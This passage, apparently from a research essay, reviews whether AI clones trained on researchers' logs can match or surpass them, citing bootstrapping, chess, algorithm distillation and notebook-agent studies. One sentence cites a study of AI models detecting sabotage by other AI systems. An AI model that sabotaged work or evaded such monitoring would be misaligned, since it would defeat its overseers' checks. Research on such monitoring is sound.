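| Reconstructed with *CoT-Factory* | 27.0% |
| Reconstructed with three earlier methods | 10.5% to 13.5% |

Across all tests, the reconstructed reasoning recovered on average about 68% of the gain from the original reasoning. The collapse after training without reasoning is probably weak evidence about research logs in particular, because that training taught a model that normally reasons to stop reasoning.

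The three earlier methods made the model worse than no training. The most harmful one rewarded explanations for making the recorded action easier to predict. Zhu and colleagues found that explanations can make the action easier to predict and still contain arithmetic errors or misread the situation. Their own method checks each claim in an explanation against the recorded history. On a subset of the tasks, this check raised the success rate from 31.3% to 37.3%. Asking a model whether the explanation was good didn't help.

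However, this check would make things worse when the real reason is missing from the log. The log contains no evidence that a colleague warned the researcher about the file, so the check would reject that true explanation and could accept a false one about the loss curve. The agents in the recordings, by contrast, had no colleagues to warn them. They reasoned from the same history that the reconstructing model saw, so the model could in principle recover their reasoning.

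*CoGTRL* (Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues, 2026) used invented reasons to train models to plan scientific research. Language models first extracted the goal, constraints and method from each of 4,990 research papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see the finished method, then wrote three versions of the thinking behind each step. Three language models scored the versions, and the highest-scoring one became training data. After supervised training on this data, the trained models received further training in which they wrote research plans and another language model rewarded both their reasoning and their steps.

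On goals taken from 50 AI papers, adding the traces to supervised training raised a small Llama model's quality score from 42.4 to 45.8. With reinforcement learning, adding them raised the score from 48.5 to 52.6. Language models gave these scores, but human experts also preferred the full method's plans in 71% of comparisons. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show whether they work.

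Kumbhar and colleagues also checked whether the traces influenced the steps. The model gave the words of a step an average probability of 0.63 after the matching trace, 0.53 after no trace and 0.47 after a trace from another paper. So the traces guide the model's plans, but this is not evidence that similar thoughts guided the scientists. GPT-4o was given a method from a paper and had to justify it, without being told about any failed attempt or broken instrument that might have led the scientists to it. Kumbhar and colleagues found no existing dataset of scientists' own thinking, and leave collecting traces written by experts to future work.

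Invented reasons therefore seem useful for teaching a model to reason before it acts, and they may often be sound. But the annotating model draws them from the log and its own general knowledge, so a clone trained on them learns partly from the annotator's judgment. To learn the researcher's reasons, the clone would need notes she wrote before she knew the result, ideally including the options she rejected.

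### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Even a researcher who wrote honest notes before every decision might leave out much of what guided her. Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi gives the examples of riding a bicycle and swimming, which he can do without being able to say how he keeps his balance or stays afloat. He explains that we know some things only by relying on them while we attend to something else. A researcher judging whether a training run is healthy may rely on features of the loss curve that she could not list.

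The sociologist Harry Collins found that this kind of knowledge matters in science when he studied how scientists passed on the skill of building a new type of laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The journals contained good information about the laser, but as he recalls in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, everyone who worked from written articles alone built lasers that looked right but didn't lase. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance, which resists rapid changes in current. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, while people who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins (2001) argues that tacit knowledge also explains some of the delay in repeating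 a difficult measurement on sapphire.

If research judgment is like this, a clone trained on logs is in the same position as the people with the circuit diagram. Asking researchers to explain more would not help much, because they don't know what they are leaving out.

The laser story also supports behavior cloning in one way. Someone who didn't understand inductance could still have built a working laser by copying an existing one exactly, including its frame. The diagram failed because it left out the frame, which a more detailed record of what people built would have included.

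Defenders of cloning can add that a model may infer unstated reasons from many varied examples. Language models learn to write grammatical sentences mostly from texts that state no rules of grammar, and a clone might similarly learn to recognize an unhealthy run from thousands of loss curves and the decisions that followed them. Swamy and colleagues' results give this some support, since they show that a learner can sometimes work out a hidden fact from a long enough history. But the fact has to leave traces in that history, and in their experiments the learners that reliably worked it out were the ones that practiced or could ask the expert.

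Tacit knowledge and hidden reasons are therefore different obstacles. A clone could learn to see what the researcher sees in a loss curve, even if she can't describe it, because the curve is in the log. It can't learn from the colleague's warning because she didn't write it down, though a few words would have been enough.

The two sides predict different results for decisions where the log contains everything the researcher could see. If the reply is right, clones should choose better in unfamiliar labs as they train on more logs and a wider variety of them, even if nobody adds explanations. If the tacit-knowledge objection is right, the clones should level off well below the experts and improve again only with richer records, such as video of people at work, or with practice alongside them.

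No one has yet tested this directly on research. Wang and colleagues found that adding more recordings of computer use brought only limited gains when the recordings came without reasons, which counts against the reply. But the reasons that later helped came from a model that had seen only the recordings. The information the clones lacked was therefore already in the recordings or in that model's general knowledge, and the clones needed the added reasons to use it.

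A lab could test how much the reasons in a team's messages and meeting notes matter by training two clones on the same projects, one with those records and one without. If both clones chose equally well in new projects that included such records, warnings like the colleague's would matter less than the example suggests. Neither side predicts that more logs will help if the warning was spoken and never recorded. A clone trained on those logs will keep removing half the files until someone records such remarks or it learns to open the file.

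## Whether an imitator can surpass the researchers it copies

Suppose a log contained everything that influenced a researcher, and a clone learned from it perfectly. The clone would then make each choice as often as she does in the same situation, so its results would be, on average, no better or worse than hers.

A clone could do better than the researcher it copies if her usual practice is good and it doesn't reproduce her slips. For example, if she usually runs a baseline first but forgets one time in ten, the clone could learn to run one every time. A clone that also reproduced her slips would do no better than she does.

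### Equations that outperform experts

Psychologists found this effect with simple equations long before language models existed. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes the method, which fits an equation to predict an expert's forecasts from the information the expert used. As in behavior cloning, the equation is fitted only to the expert's choices, not to what actually happened.

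Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied the method to 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg modeled each psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of the patients' 11 test scores, then compared both the ratings and the model's predictions with the actual diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The improvement was small, with the average correlation with the diagnosis rising from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for the models.

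Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist may rate the same test results differently when bored, tired or ill, while an equation always gives the same answer. But an equation also discards any good judgment that isn't a weighted sum of the scores. The net gain in correlation is

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All four quantities are correlations. Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and G measures how closely the expert's own weighted sum agrees with that one. Rₛ measures how closely the expert sticks to her weighted sum, and C measures whether her departures from it tend to be in the right direction. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Compared with the psychologist, her weighted sum therefore gained 0.072 in correlation with the diagnosis by never departing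 from the weights and lost 0.046 by missing the correct departures, for a net gain of about 0.03.

A clone that ignores a researcher's departures from routine could do worse than she does, because those departures may include her best decisions. If they are mostly lapses, the clone will do better.

The effect is common but usually small. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, such as predicting bankruptcies and students' grades. The equation beat the people it copied on 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, although Kaufmann and Wittmann did not find clear evidence that expertise explained the difference. If research is similar, models that copy the best researchers would improve on them the least.

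### Random weights do just as well

Robyn Dawes, who had found the same effect in graduate admissions, withdrew his explanation of it in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong". In 1971, he had thought that these equations capture the essence of an expert's judgment by extracting the valid principles that the expert follows imperfectly, provided that the expert's lapses aren't systematic.

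Dawes asked a research assistant to build 10,000 equations for each data set, with weights that were random except that each variable had to count in the right direction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the average correlations with the true outcome for Goldberg's psychologists and for an admissions committee at the University of Oregon.

| Source of the prediction | Psychotic or neurotic | Later success in graduate school |
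|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Equations fitted to the experts | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Equations with random weights | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Equations with equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The committee figure comes from only 23 students, but the pattern held in the other studies that Dawes examined. An equation can beat an expert just by using the right variables consistently. Likewise, a clone that outperformed its researchers might have learned only to apply a sensible routine every time. The control proposed earlier, a second clone trained on logs with shuffled choices, would serve as the same kind of baseline as Dawes's random weights.

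Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing and describing the relevant information than at combining it. In one example, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated how severe the disease was. An equation that used the recorded features predicted how long the patients survived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

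In all of these studies, someone had already chosen the variables. No one gives our researcher a list of 11 numbers at step 20,000, and the hard part may be thinking to check the data file at all. So the results are encouraging about a clone's ability to weigh familiar evidence, but they are weak evidence about whether it would know what to check.

### Taking the most common choice

A fitted equation gives a single answer for each case, which removes much of the noise in the judgments it was fitted to. The noise returns if a behavior-cloned model picks options at random with the probabilities it learned.

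*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a clone can't beat the best of its demonstrators if it picks actions with the probabilities it learned from them. In the paper's setup, a randomly chosen expert makes each decision, so the best possible clone learns the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward in each situation is then the average of theirs, so its overall expected reward can't exceed the best expert's. Even unlimited data would not change this.

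The temperature, a setting that controls how much a model favors its more likely options, can change this. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. A common way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature close to 0, the model takes its most likely option every time. Zhang and colleagues compare always taking the most likely option to a vote among the experts, and show that a low enough temperature lets the clone beat every expert if and only if always taking its top choice would.

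Suppose researchers face three options. They pick the best one half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A clone of them is right 50% of the time if it samples at a temperature of 1, and always right if it takes its top choice. This can work even if all the decisions come from one researcher who is sometimes careless, because the clone's top choice is then the one she makes most often in similar situations.

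If 60% of researchers make the same mistake and 40% choose correctly, an imitator that matches those proportions will be right 40% of the time when it samples its answer, but never when it picks its most likely answer.

| Temperature | Right when choices split 50–25–25 and the best option leads | Right when choices split 60–40 and a shared mistake leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 31% |
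| 0.25 | 89% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the clone pick its demonstrators' most common choice more often, so it does better than they do if that choice is right and worse if it is wrong. The log alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

Varied wording in research logs can also hide the most common decision. If half of the researchers inspect the data but describe this in five equally common ways, each wording has a probability of 10%. If another 25% lower the learning rate and all describe it the same way, "Lower the learning rate" is the most likely entry. To find the most common decision, the clone would need to generate many answers, group them by decision and choose the largest group.

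### Chess players rated below 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They trained small language models on games from the website Lichess between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data gave each game as a string of moves, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against a chess program with a known rating.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

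Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common choice. Something similar could matter in research, where one bad decision, such as trusting a result from a faulty baseline, can waste weeks of otherwise competent work.

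Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its players were too alike. They found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. On this view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but 1500-rated players lack knowledge that 2000-rated players have, and voting cannot supply that knowledge when few of the voters have it.

Three models are too few to establish this explanation, though it fits the smaller gains for experts in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review. If the explanation is right, a model cloned from top researchers would be less likely to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find new solutions that human experts couldn't.

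More encouragingly, the chess models improved even though most positions after about the sixteenth move appear only once in the data, which leaves no literal vote to count. Presumably they had learned to treat similar positions alike. A clone would have to treat similar research histories alike.

### Combining what different researchers know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a clone can beat its sources: denoising, which removes independent errors by voting, as in the chess experiment; selection, which relies on different experts for different topics; and generalization, which combines the experts' knowledge to answer questions that none of them could. They tested all three by training language models on paragraphs about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs about them, wrote the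 paragraphs.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew only a fifth of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. A model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When models sampled answers at a temperature of 1, they did only about as well as the experts.

Selection can work even when experts share misconceptions, provided that each expert produces more data on the topics she knows best. Suppose one researcher makes the right decision on 90% of data problems and 50% of optimizer problems, and a colleague has the opposite strengths. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, each researcher is right 70% of the time overall. If each handles 80% of the logged problems in her own specialty, a clone that samples from what it learned is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82% of the time. This does not contradict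 the theorem in *Transcendence*, because the theorem assumes that every expert is equally likely to handle each problem.

Research logs probably meet this condition to some extent, because researchers specialize. But if a lab gives its data problems to whoever joined most recently, most of the logged decisions on those problems will come from people who don't specialize in them. If the two researchers each handled only 20% of the problems in their own specialty, the clone would be right 58% of the time.

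Generalization was the hardest. One expert might know who employs a fictional person, and another might know which city that employer is in. The model then has to name the city where the person works. It got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names tend to appear together. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

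A clone could combine research logs in the same way. One team's logs might show that a certain compression tool sometimes damages files, and another's that damaged files make the loss jump. A clone trained on both could suspect the tool when the loss jumps, although neither team had. This would be an advantage over any one researcher. But Abreu and colleagues' experts wrote down facts, while a log of decisions may not state the relevant fact. Abreu and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources had.

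### Clones that make fewer mistakes

The experiment closest to scientific work involves labeling data. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, Chandok and Park (2026) built nine artificial tasks, such as tracking neurons through a deforming image and following cells as they divide. They wrote programs that imitated human annotators by moving through the images, placing markers, checking their work, and sometimes making and undoing mistakes. The behavior-cloned models learned to predict the next click from screenshots and earlier clicks.

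Chandok and Park examined one task in detail, which involved clicking colored dots in a fixed order. In the training data, 9.2% of the markers were mistakes, compared with 1.0% when the clone worked by itself. The clone rarely used the undo button when working by itself, but when they placed it just after a mistake, it chose to undo almost every time, which suggests that it had learned to correct errors.

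Research logs contain detours, but a clone trained on logs with mistakes doesn't necessarily make them as often, and it can still learn how to recover from them. The clone learned early how to use the buttons, and much later how to recognize when it should undo something. If the same happens with research logs, a clone trained on too few of them would look as if it could learn only workflow.

Annotation differs from choosing experiments, however, because the right answer is usually visible on the screen, and the programs undid their simulated mistakes soon after making them. A researcher who picks the wrong baseline may not find out for months, if ever. Annotation is a better guide to the parts of research that involve careful checking, such as reading a plot or spotting a badly formatted file. On those tasks, a clone may well become more reliable than the people it copied.

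Chandok and Park attribute the drop in mistakes to models' known tendency to underproduce whatever is rare in their training data. They warn that this can also suppress rare but critical actions. Giving up on a project is one such action. Suppose a typical researcher has a 30% chance of stopping a hopeless project at each weekly review. A clone that samples from the same probabilities will stop after 3.3 reviews on average. A clone that always takes its most likely action will never stop, because continuing is the more common decision at every review.

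### Which errors researchers share

Denoising would help a research clone only to the extent that researchers' errors are independent. Some clearly are, such as typing the wrong setting, misreading a plot, or forgetting a result from the previous month. Others are likely to be shared, because researchers read the same papers, start from the same code and submit to the same conferences. They may all keep a poor default setting from a popular codebase, or report a single seed because reviewers accept it. A majority vote over their choices would remove the typing errors, but if most researchers keep the poor default, the clone would always keep it too.

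Researchers recognized this limit in early work on bootstrapping. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's (1965) warning that if judges have "common misconceptions" about a piece of information, a model of their judgments will use it badly too.

Data from more labs could turn some shared errors into independent ones. Suppose that in each of five labs, researchers make the right choice 40% of the time and their lab's favorite wrong choice 60% of the time. A clone that picks the most common choice in one lab's logs is always wrong. If the five labs have different favorites, the combined logs contain the right choice 40% of the time and each wrong choice only 12% of the time, so a clone that picks the most common choice is always right. This fails if the clone can tell which lab it is in, or if the whole field favors the same wrong choice.

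To check whether the researchers' errors are mostly independent or shared, a tester could run the clone at several sampling temperatures on the prepared training runs described earlier, where the cause of each jump in the loss is known. If its choices improved as the temperature fell, the researchers' errors in those situations were mostly independent. If its choices got worse, the researchers' most common choice was usually a mistake.

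Even a vote that removes a lot of noise may be less accurate than the best voter. The average rating of all 29 of Goldberg's psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.39 for the best. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had AI models from different companies deliberate together. Google's Gemini forecast more accurately by itself than the group did, but no single model was significantly better than the group at spotting sabotage by AI systems. Pooling seems to do the most harm when one member is clearly better than the others.

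### One researcher or the average

Researchers can disagree without either being wrong. When Baig and colleagues' experts disagreed about research proposals, some had misread them, but others had different priorities. Suppose half of a lab's researchers run many small experiments before a large one, and the other half go straight to the large one and study it closely. Both approaches can work. If a clone chose between them independently at each of five connected decisions, only about 6% of its projects would follow one approach throughout. But a clone's input includes its own history, so after the first decision or two it can infer which kind of researcher it is imitating and continue accordingly.

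If 55% of researchers prefer to start with small experiments, a clone that always takes the top choice will start with them every time. This might not harm a single project, but if many labs used the same clone, the other approach could disappear even where it works better.

An alternative is to model one researcher at a time. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for research ideas in *TIGER*, using ratings instead of logs. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write ideas that the rating model would score highly.

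The rating models learned something about individuals. Given pairs of ideas that a PhD researcher had rated differently, the researcher's own model ordered 77% of them correctly for one researcher and 80% for the other. Each researcher's model ordered 75% of the other's pairs correctly. The small gap suggests that most of what the models learned was common to both people, which could be sound judgment or a shared bias that a vote would amplify.

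Evidence that the method produces better ideas is weaker. The PhD researchers preferred ideas from their own tailored model to those from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 pairs, which could be due to chance. For one of the language-model raters, Gu and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. That rater rated the full version above one without general quality checks in 69 of 76 pairs, and above one without the model of the rater's taste in 51 of 76. So the general checks seem to have mattered more than modeling the rater's taste. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether they would lead to good research.

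Modeling one researcher removes some of her noise but keeps all her biases, which other people's decisions might have corrected. In Goldberg's data, averaging the psychologists' judgments gave a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.31 for a model of a typical psychologist. However, the best model of an individual psychologist reached 0.43.

But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that psychologist without knowing the true diagnoses. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Equations for psychologists who mostly agreed with the group did about as well as the group average, while those for psychologists who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse. A lab choosing whom to clone would face the same difficulty, because a researcher whose choices look unusual in the logs could be the best person to copy or the worst. The lab could tell which only from how her projects turned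 out.

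## Copying choices and copying how a researcher learns

Any researcher a lab copies will probably be better at research in five years, but a clone of her current choices will not. The clone copies her policy, which is how she would respond to a project today, but not her learning process, which is how experience changes that policy. A good policy may be enough in a familiar field. In a new field, some of her habits will stop working, and her judgment may depend on how quickly she notices and what she does about it.

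### A lab with clean data

Suppose that inspecting the data after a jump in the loss takes an hour, and that missing a corrupted file wastes five. Inspecting is then worthwhile if the chance of a corrupted file is at least 20%. Our researcher estimates this chance from her record in the current lab:

(1 + corrupted files found) / (2 + inspections made)

Her estimate starts at 1/2. In a lab with clean data, each inspection that finds nothing lowers it, to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and then 1/6, so she stops after the fourth inspection.

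Two teams now clone her. The first team trains on her best decisions, which are all inspections that found a corrupted file, and its clone inspects after every jump. The second team trains on her complete logs from many labs, including the inspections that found nothing and the later jumps she didn't inspect. Its clone can learn to stop after four failures if it sees enough of the project's history to count them. Over 40 jumps in a new lab with clean data, the first clone wastes 40 hours and the second wastes four.

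Both teams used the same loss, and neither clone's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior) change in the new lab. The second clone adapts only because its history grows. A policy can depend on everything in the history, so cloning can copy at least this simple kind of learning. It is less clear whether cloning can copy the kind of learning that turns a beginner into an expert.

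### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) that imitation can't teach a model how to keep learning. A learner capable of what Byrnes calls "real" continual learning has one rule for choosing actions and another for permanently changing its weights, and it can build new knowledge on what it learned earlier. Byrnes's examples include the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both can work out things nobody has shown them.

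A trained clone normally runs with fixed weights, so only its activations (the temporary values it computes from its input) change. To copy a learner, it would have to reproduce with activations alone what the learner does by changing its own weights millions of times.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program, including the learner's own. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can represent far fewer programs. Training finds the transformer that best fits the recorded actions, and Byrnes doesn't expect that transformer to contain a complete second learning algorithm. His last premise is that the only practical way to find out where millions of weight changes lead is to make them. Anyone who does that is running the learner itself rather than imitating it.

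For example, a transformer might be trained to imitate a game-playing network as the network improves over a million steps. Byrnes predicts that the network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, but the transformer, once its weights are frozen, would not. Similarly, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person today, or imitate her after a month of studying an introductory subject. But he thinks it can't imitate how she learned during that month well enough to spend years building a new field.

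Byrnes accepts that a model may be able to imitate a few steps of learning, perhaps as much as people manage in a minute. He doesn't intend the argument to show that language models are unintelligent or could never become superintelligent. One commenter pointed out that Byrnes doesn't say how many steps of learning a transformer of a given size could imitate. The last two premises are judgments about what is practical, and a year of research falls somewhere between a minute of learning and millions of steps.

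### Notes, memory and how much there is to learn

The longest exchange in the comments was about notes that a language model writes for itself. A model can read what it has written, which lets it reason in more steps than a single pass through the network allows. One commenter argued that a model could therefore write an explanation of a new concept and build on it later. Byrnes replied that notes are only more text, which the model reads "with fresh eyes" every time. He predicted that a model trained only on texts from before linear algebra existed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its input, could not do new work in linear algebra, and that its own notes would make no more sense to it than the textbooks. Nobody has run this experiment. The commenter agreed that current models would fail, but thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes it could use.

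Another commenter blamed the architecture instead of imitation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can do only about that many learning steps in sequence. Recurrent networks, which update a running memory as they read, don't have this limit. Someone else trained a small recurrent network to imitate a strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that it kept learning successfully until round 100. Byrnes accepts that a network with an enormous memory could in principle imitate another network's weight changes, but doubts that training would ever produce one that does.

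For research logs, the most important reply is that AI research may not need this much learning. Today's models already know a great deal of statistics, programming and machine learning, and much useful work may consist of applying that knowledge. A clone would then have to learn things like which files tend to be corrupted in a particular lab, rather than invent a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes's argument does little to rule this out, and it matters more for projects that need concepts missing from the clone's training.

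A lab could also retrain its clone every few months on the projects the clone had worked on. Byrnes would count this as real continual learning, whether or not it worked well. But the learning would come from the retraining, so the clone wouldn't need to have copied anyone's learning process.

### Training on whole learning histories

Algorithm distillation is a direct attempt to copy a learning process. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran reinforcement learning algorithms on many small tasks and recorded their full training histories, from the first poor attempts to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer on these histories by behavior cloning. Its input covered several attempts at a task by an algorithm that was still improving, so to predict the algorithm's actions well, the transformer had to learn how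 the algorithm improved.

In one set of tasks, an agent had 20 moves to find a hidden goal in a nine-by-nine room. It could see only its own position and received a reward at the goal. With its weights fixed, the clone improved from one attempt to the next on goals it had not seen in training. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which could be placed in 6,561 different ways. The clone trained on fewer than 2,000 of these but became nearly optimal on mostly new ones. It also learned from less experience than the original algorithm, although the original ended up slightly better.

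Laskin and colleagues trained another clone the same way, but only on expert play. In most of the tasks it failed to explore or improve. When they gave both clones a record of mediocre play to continue from, the clone trained on expert play stayed at roughly that level, while the clone trained on whole histories improved until it was close to optimal. Clones learned nearly optimal behavior only if their input covered two to four attempts.

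### Did the clone learn how to learn?

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. The room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a clone could do well by going back to where an earlier attempt ended in a reward, or wandering around if none did. The clone of experts couldn't have learned this rule, because every attempt in its training data succeeded, leaving no examples of what to do after a failure. The post proposes testing whether a clone trained on rooms can learn a very different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

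One result from Laskin and colleagues counts slightly against this explanation. They trained a clone on sets of ten slot machines in which the odd-numbered machines usually paid best, then tested it on sets where the even-numbered ones did. It learned almost as well as the original algorithm, so it had not just memorized which machines were good. Still, a simple rule such as "go back to what paid" would also do fairly well on this test.

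Byrnes similarly objects that someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, then beats the same opponent in two, has learned how to beat that opponent but may have learned nothing about how to learn. He proposes cutting off the training histories well before the original algorithm has finished improving, then checking whether the clone outperforms everything in its training data. One commenter cited *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which extends the method to continuous control tasks with longer histories. Byrnes was not persuaded, because one of the paper's main graphs had no learning curves in which the clone outperformed its training data. The network that kept learning until round 100 comes closer to passing this test, but only on a very simple problem.

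Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what an ideal clone of this kind would do. If x is the history and M is one of the training tasks, then

π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P(a | x, M), summed over the tasks M

The clone infers which task it probably faces, then acts as the original algorithm would. If the clone's input x is the complete history, this inference makes no difference, because the algorithm used only that same history. The inference matters when x is missing the earlier part of the history.

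Ma and colleagues tested this loss of history by inserting meaningless steps halfway through a slot-machine task. A clone with a short input lost what it had learned and had to explore again. A clone with a long input handled 50 meaningless steps, the number in its training data, but did much worse with 100 or 200. A third clone, which compressed older history into a small memory, matched the original algorithm even at 200. A clone of a researcher would need a similar memory, because the useful lesson may be thousands of log entries back.

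Copying a learning process also copies its faults. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that models trained to copy a reinforcement learning algorithm tend to reproduce its inefficient behavior. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in data closer to a research log, described in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. They recorded 557,100 automated searches for good settings, mostly for machine-learning models, with up to 100 trials and their scores in each record. Models trained on these records often performed about as well as the search methods they copied, even on new tasks. The match was weaker on unfamiliar mathematical functions, and Klein and colleagues describe their models as "bounded by the performance of the original optimizers".

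Song, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a way past this limit in *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization*. They trained a model on searches by seven methods and labeled each step with how far the remaining trials fell short of the best known result. When they asked for a shortfall of zero, the model matched or beat the best of the seven methods on six of eight problems. A plain clone mostly did worse because it copied the methods' average behavior. But the labels require a score for every trial and an idea of the best possible result, and research logs rarely provide either.

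### What years of logs would add

A collection of a researcher's best decisions is like the expert play used to train Laskin and colleagues' second clone, which learned little from it about improving. A log that spans years also shows what she did before she knew better, and sometimes what changed her mind. Adding mistakes to good decisions may not give the same benefit. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried training on artificial histories made by mixing random errors into a skilled agent's actions. The resulting clone generalized poorly to unfamiliar situations, which the paper attributes to the histories not reflecting how an agent really learns.

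However, our researcher may have stopped inspecting the data for a reason the log doesn't record, such as a conversation at a conference. A clone might then learn that later entries contain fewer inspections, and inspect less as the years went by, whether or not the data was clean. It might also act like a beginner whenever it started with an empty log.

The logs also need to include the kinds of change that the clone should learn to handle. Suppose that 20 inspections in a row find corrupted files, and then the lab fixes its data. Our researcher's estimate is now 21/22, and her formula will have her make 84 fruitless inspections before she stops. A colleague who uses the same formula but counts only the last ten inspections will stop after nine. In a lab where the data was clean from the start, both would stop after four, so logs from such labs can't teach a clone which rule is better. *In-Context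 Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, makes the more general point that histories of a strong learner on unchanging tasks may not teach a model to detect change.

Another obstacle is the number of learning histories needed. Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 for their simple rooms, but each researcher's career would provide only one. Treating each project as a learning history is more realistic, because researchers also learn within projects and a lab has many more projects than researchers.

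A tester could check whether a clone had copied more than a rule about data files by looking at habits that no one in the logs gives up. For example, every researcher in the logs might keep rerunning failed experiments with new seeds because this usually helps. If the clone stopped rerunning experiments in a new field where reruns never helped, it would have learned something more general about when to drop a habit.

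### A notebook instead of new weights

Byrnes and the commenters disagreed about whether written notes can replace changes to a model's weights. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this question with an agent whose language model's weights never change. The agent writes programs to solve difficult optimization and programming problems. After each program is scored, the agent writes the next one and updates a short document about what it has tried, what failed and why. It can also look up any earlier program or result in a complete log.

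In one problem, the agent had to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible relative to the area the points covered. Its fifth program tried a symmetrical arrangement but crashed because it set limits for nine parameters when there were ten. The agent recorded the crash as a bug and the idea as untested, and its next program fixed the bug and set a new record. It later warned in its notes that adding more search methods used up the time limit and lowered the score. After failing to beat its program from attempt 33 in 43 tries, the agent returned to that program at attempt 77 and improved it slightly. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped reasonable ideas after weak tests, and notes like these might have helped them.

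Yuan and colleagues compared LabBook with three methods that build each new program from a few selected earlier ones. On 49 problems, LabBook reached the best competitor's final average score for 30% less money with one language model and 49% less with another. They also tested versions of LabBook with parts removed on nine further tasks. The table shows each version's average score, where 1 would mean that it matched the best version's result on every task.

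| What the agent could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Notes and lookups in the log | 0.998 |
| Lookups, but no lasting notes | 0.979 |
| The whole history at once | 0.949 |
| Notes, but no lookups | 0.906 |
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 0.873 |

Removing the notes reduced performance much less than removing the lookups did, so the written lessons helped, but the agent relied more on looking up the exact program or result. Giving it the whole history worked less well and cost more than twice as much.

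LabBook's notes served some of the functions of learning within a project, but the conditions were favorable. Every attempt received a score, and the lessons concerned methods the language model already knew. The tasks didn't test whether notes help with concepts the model doesn't know, as in Byrnes's linear algebra example. The notes started blank for each problem, so the agent carried no lessons from one to the next.

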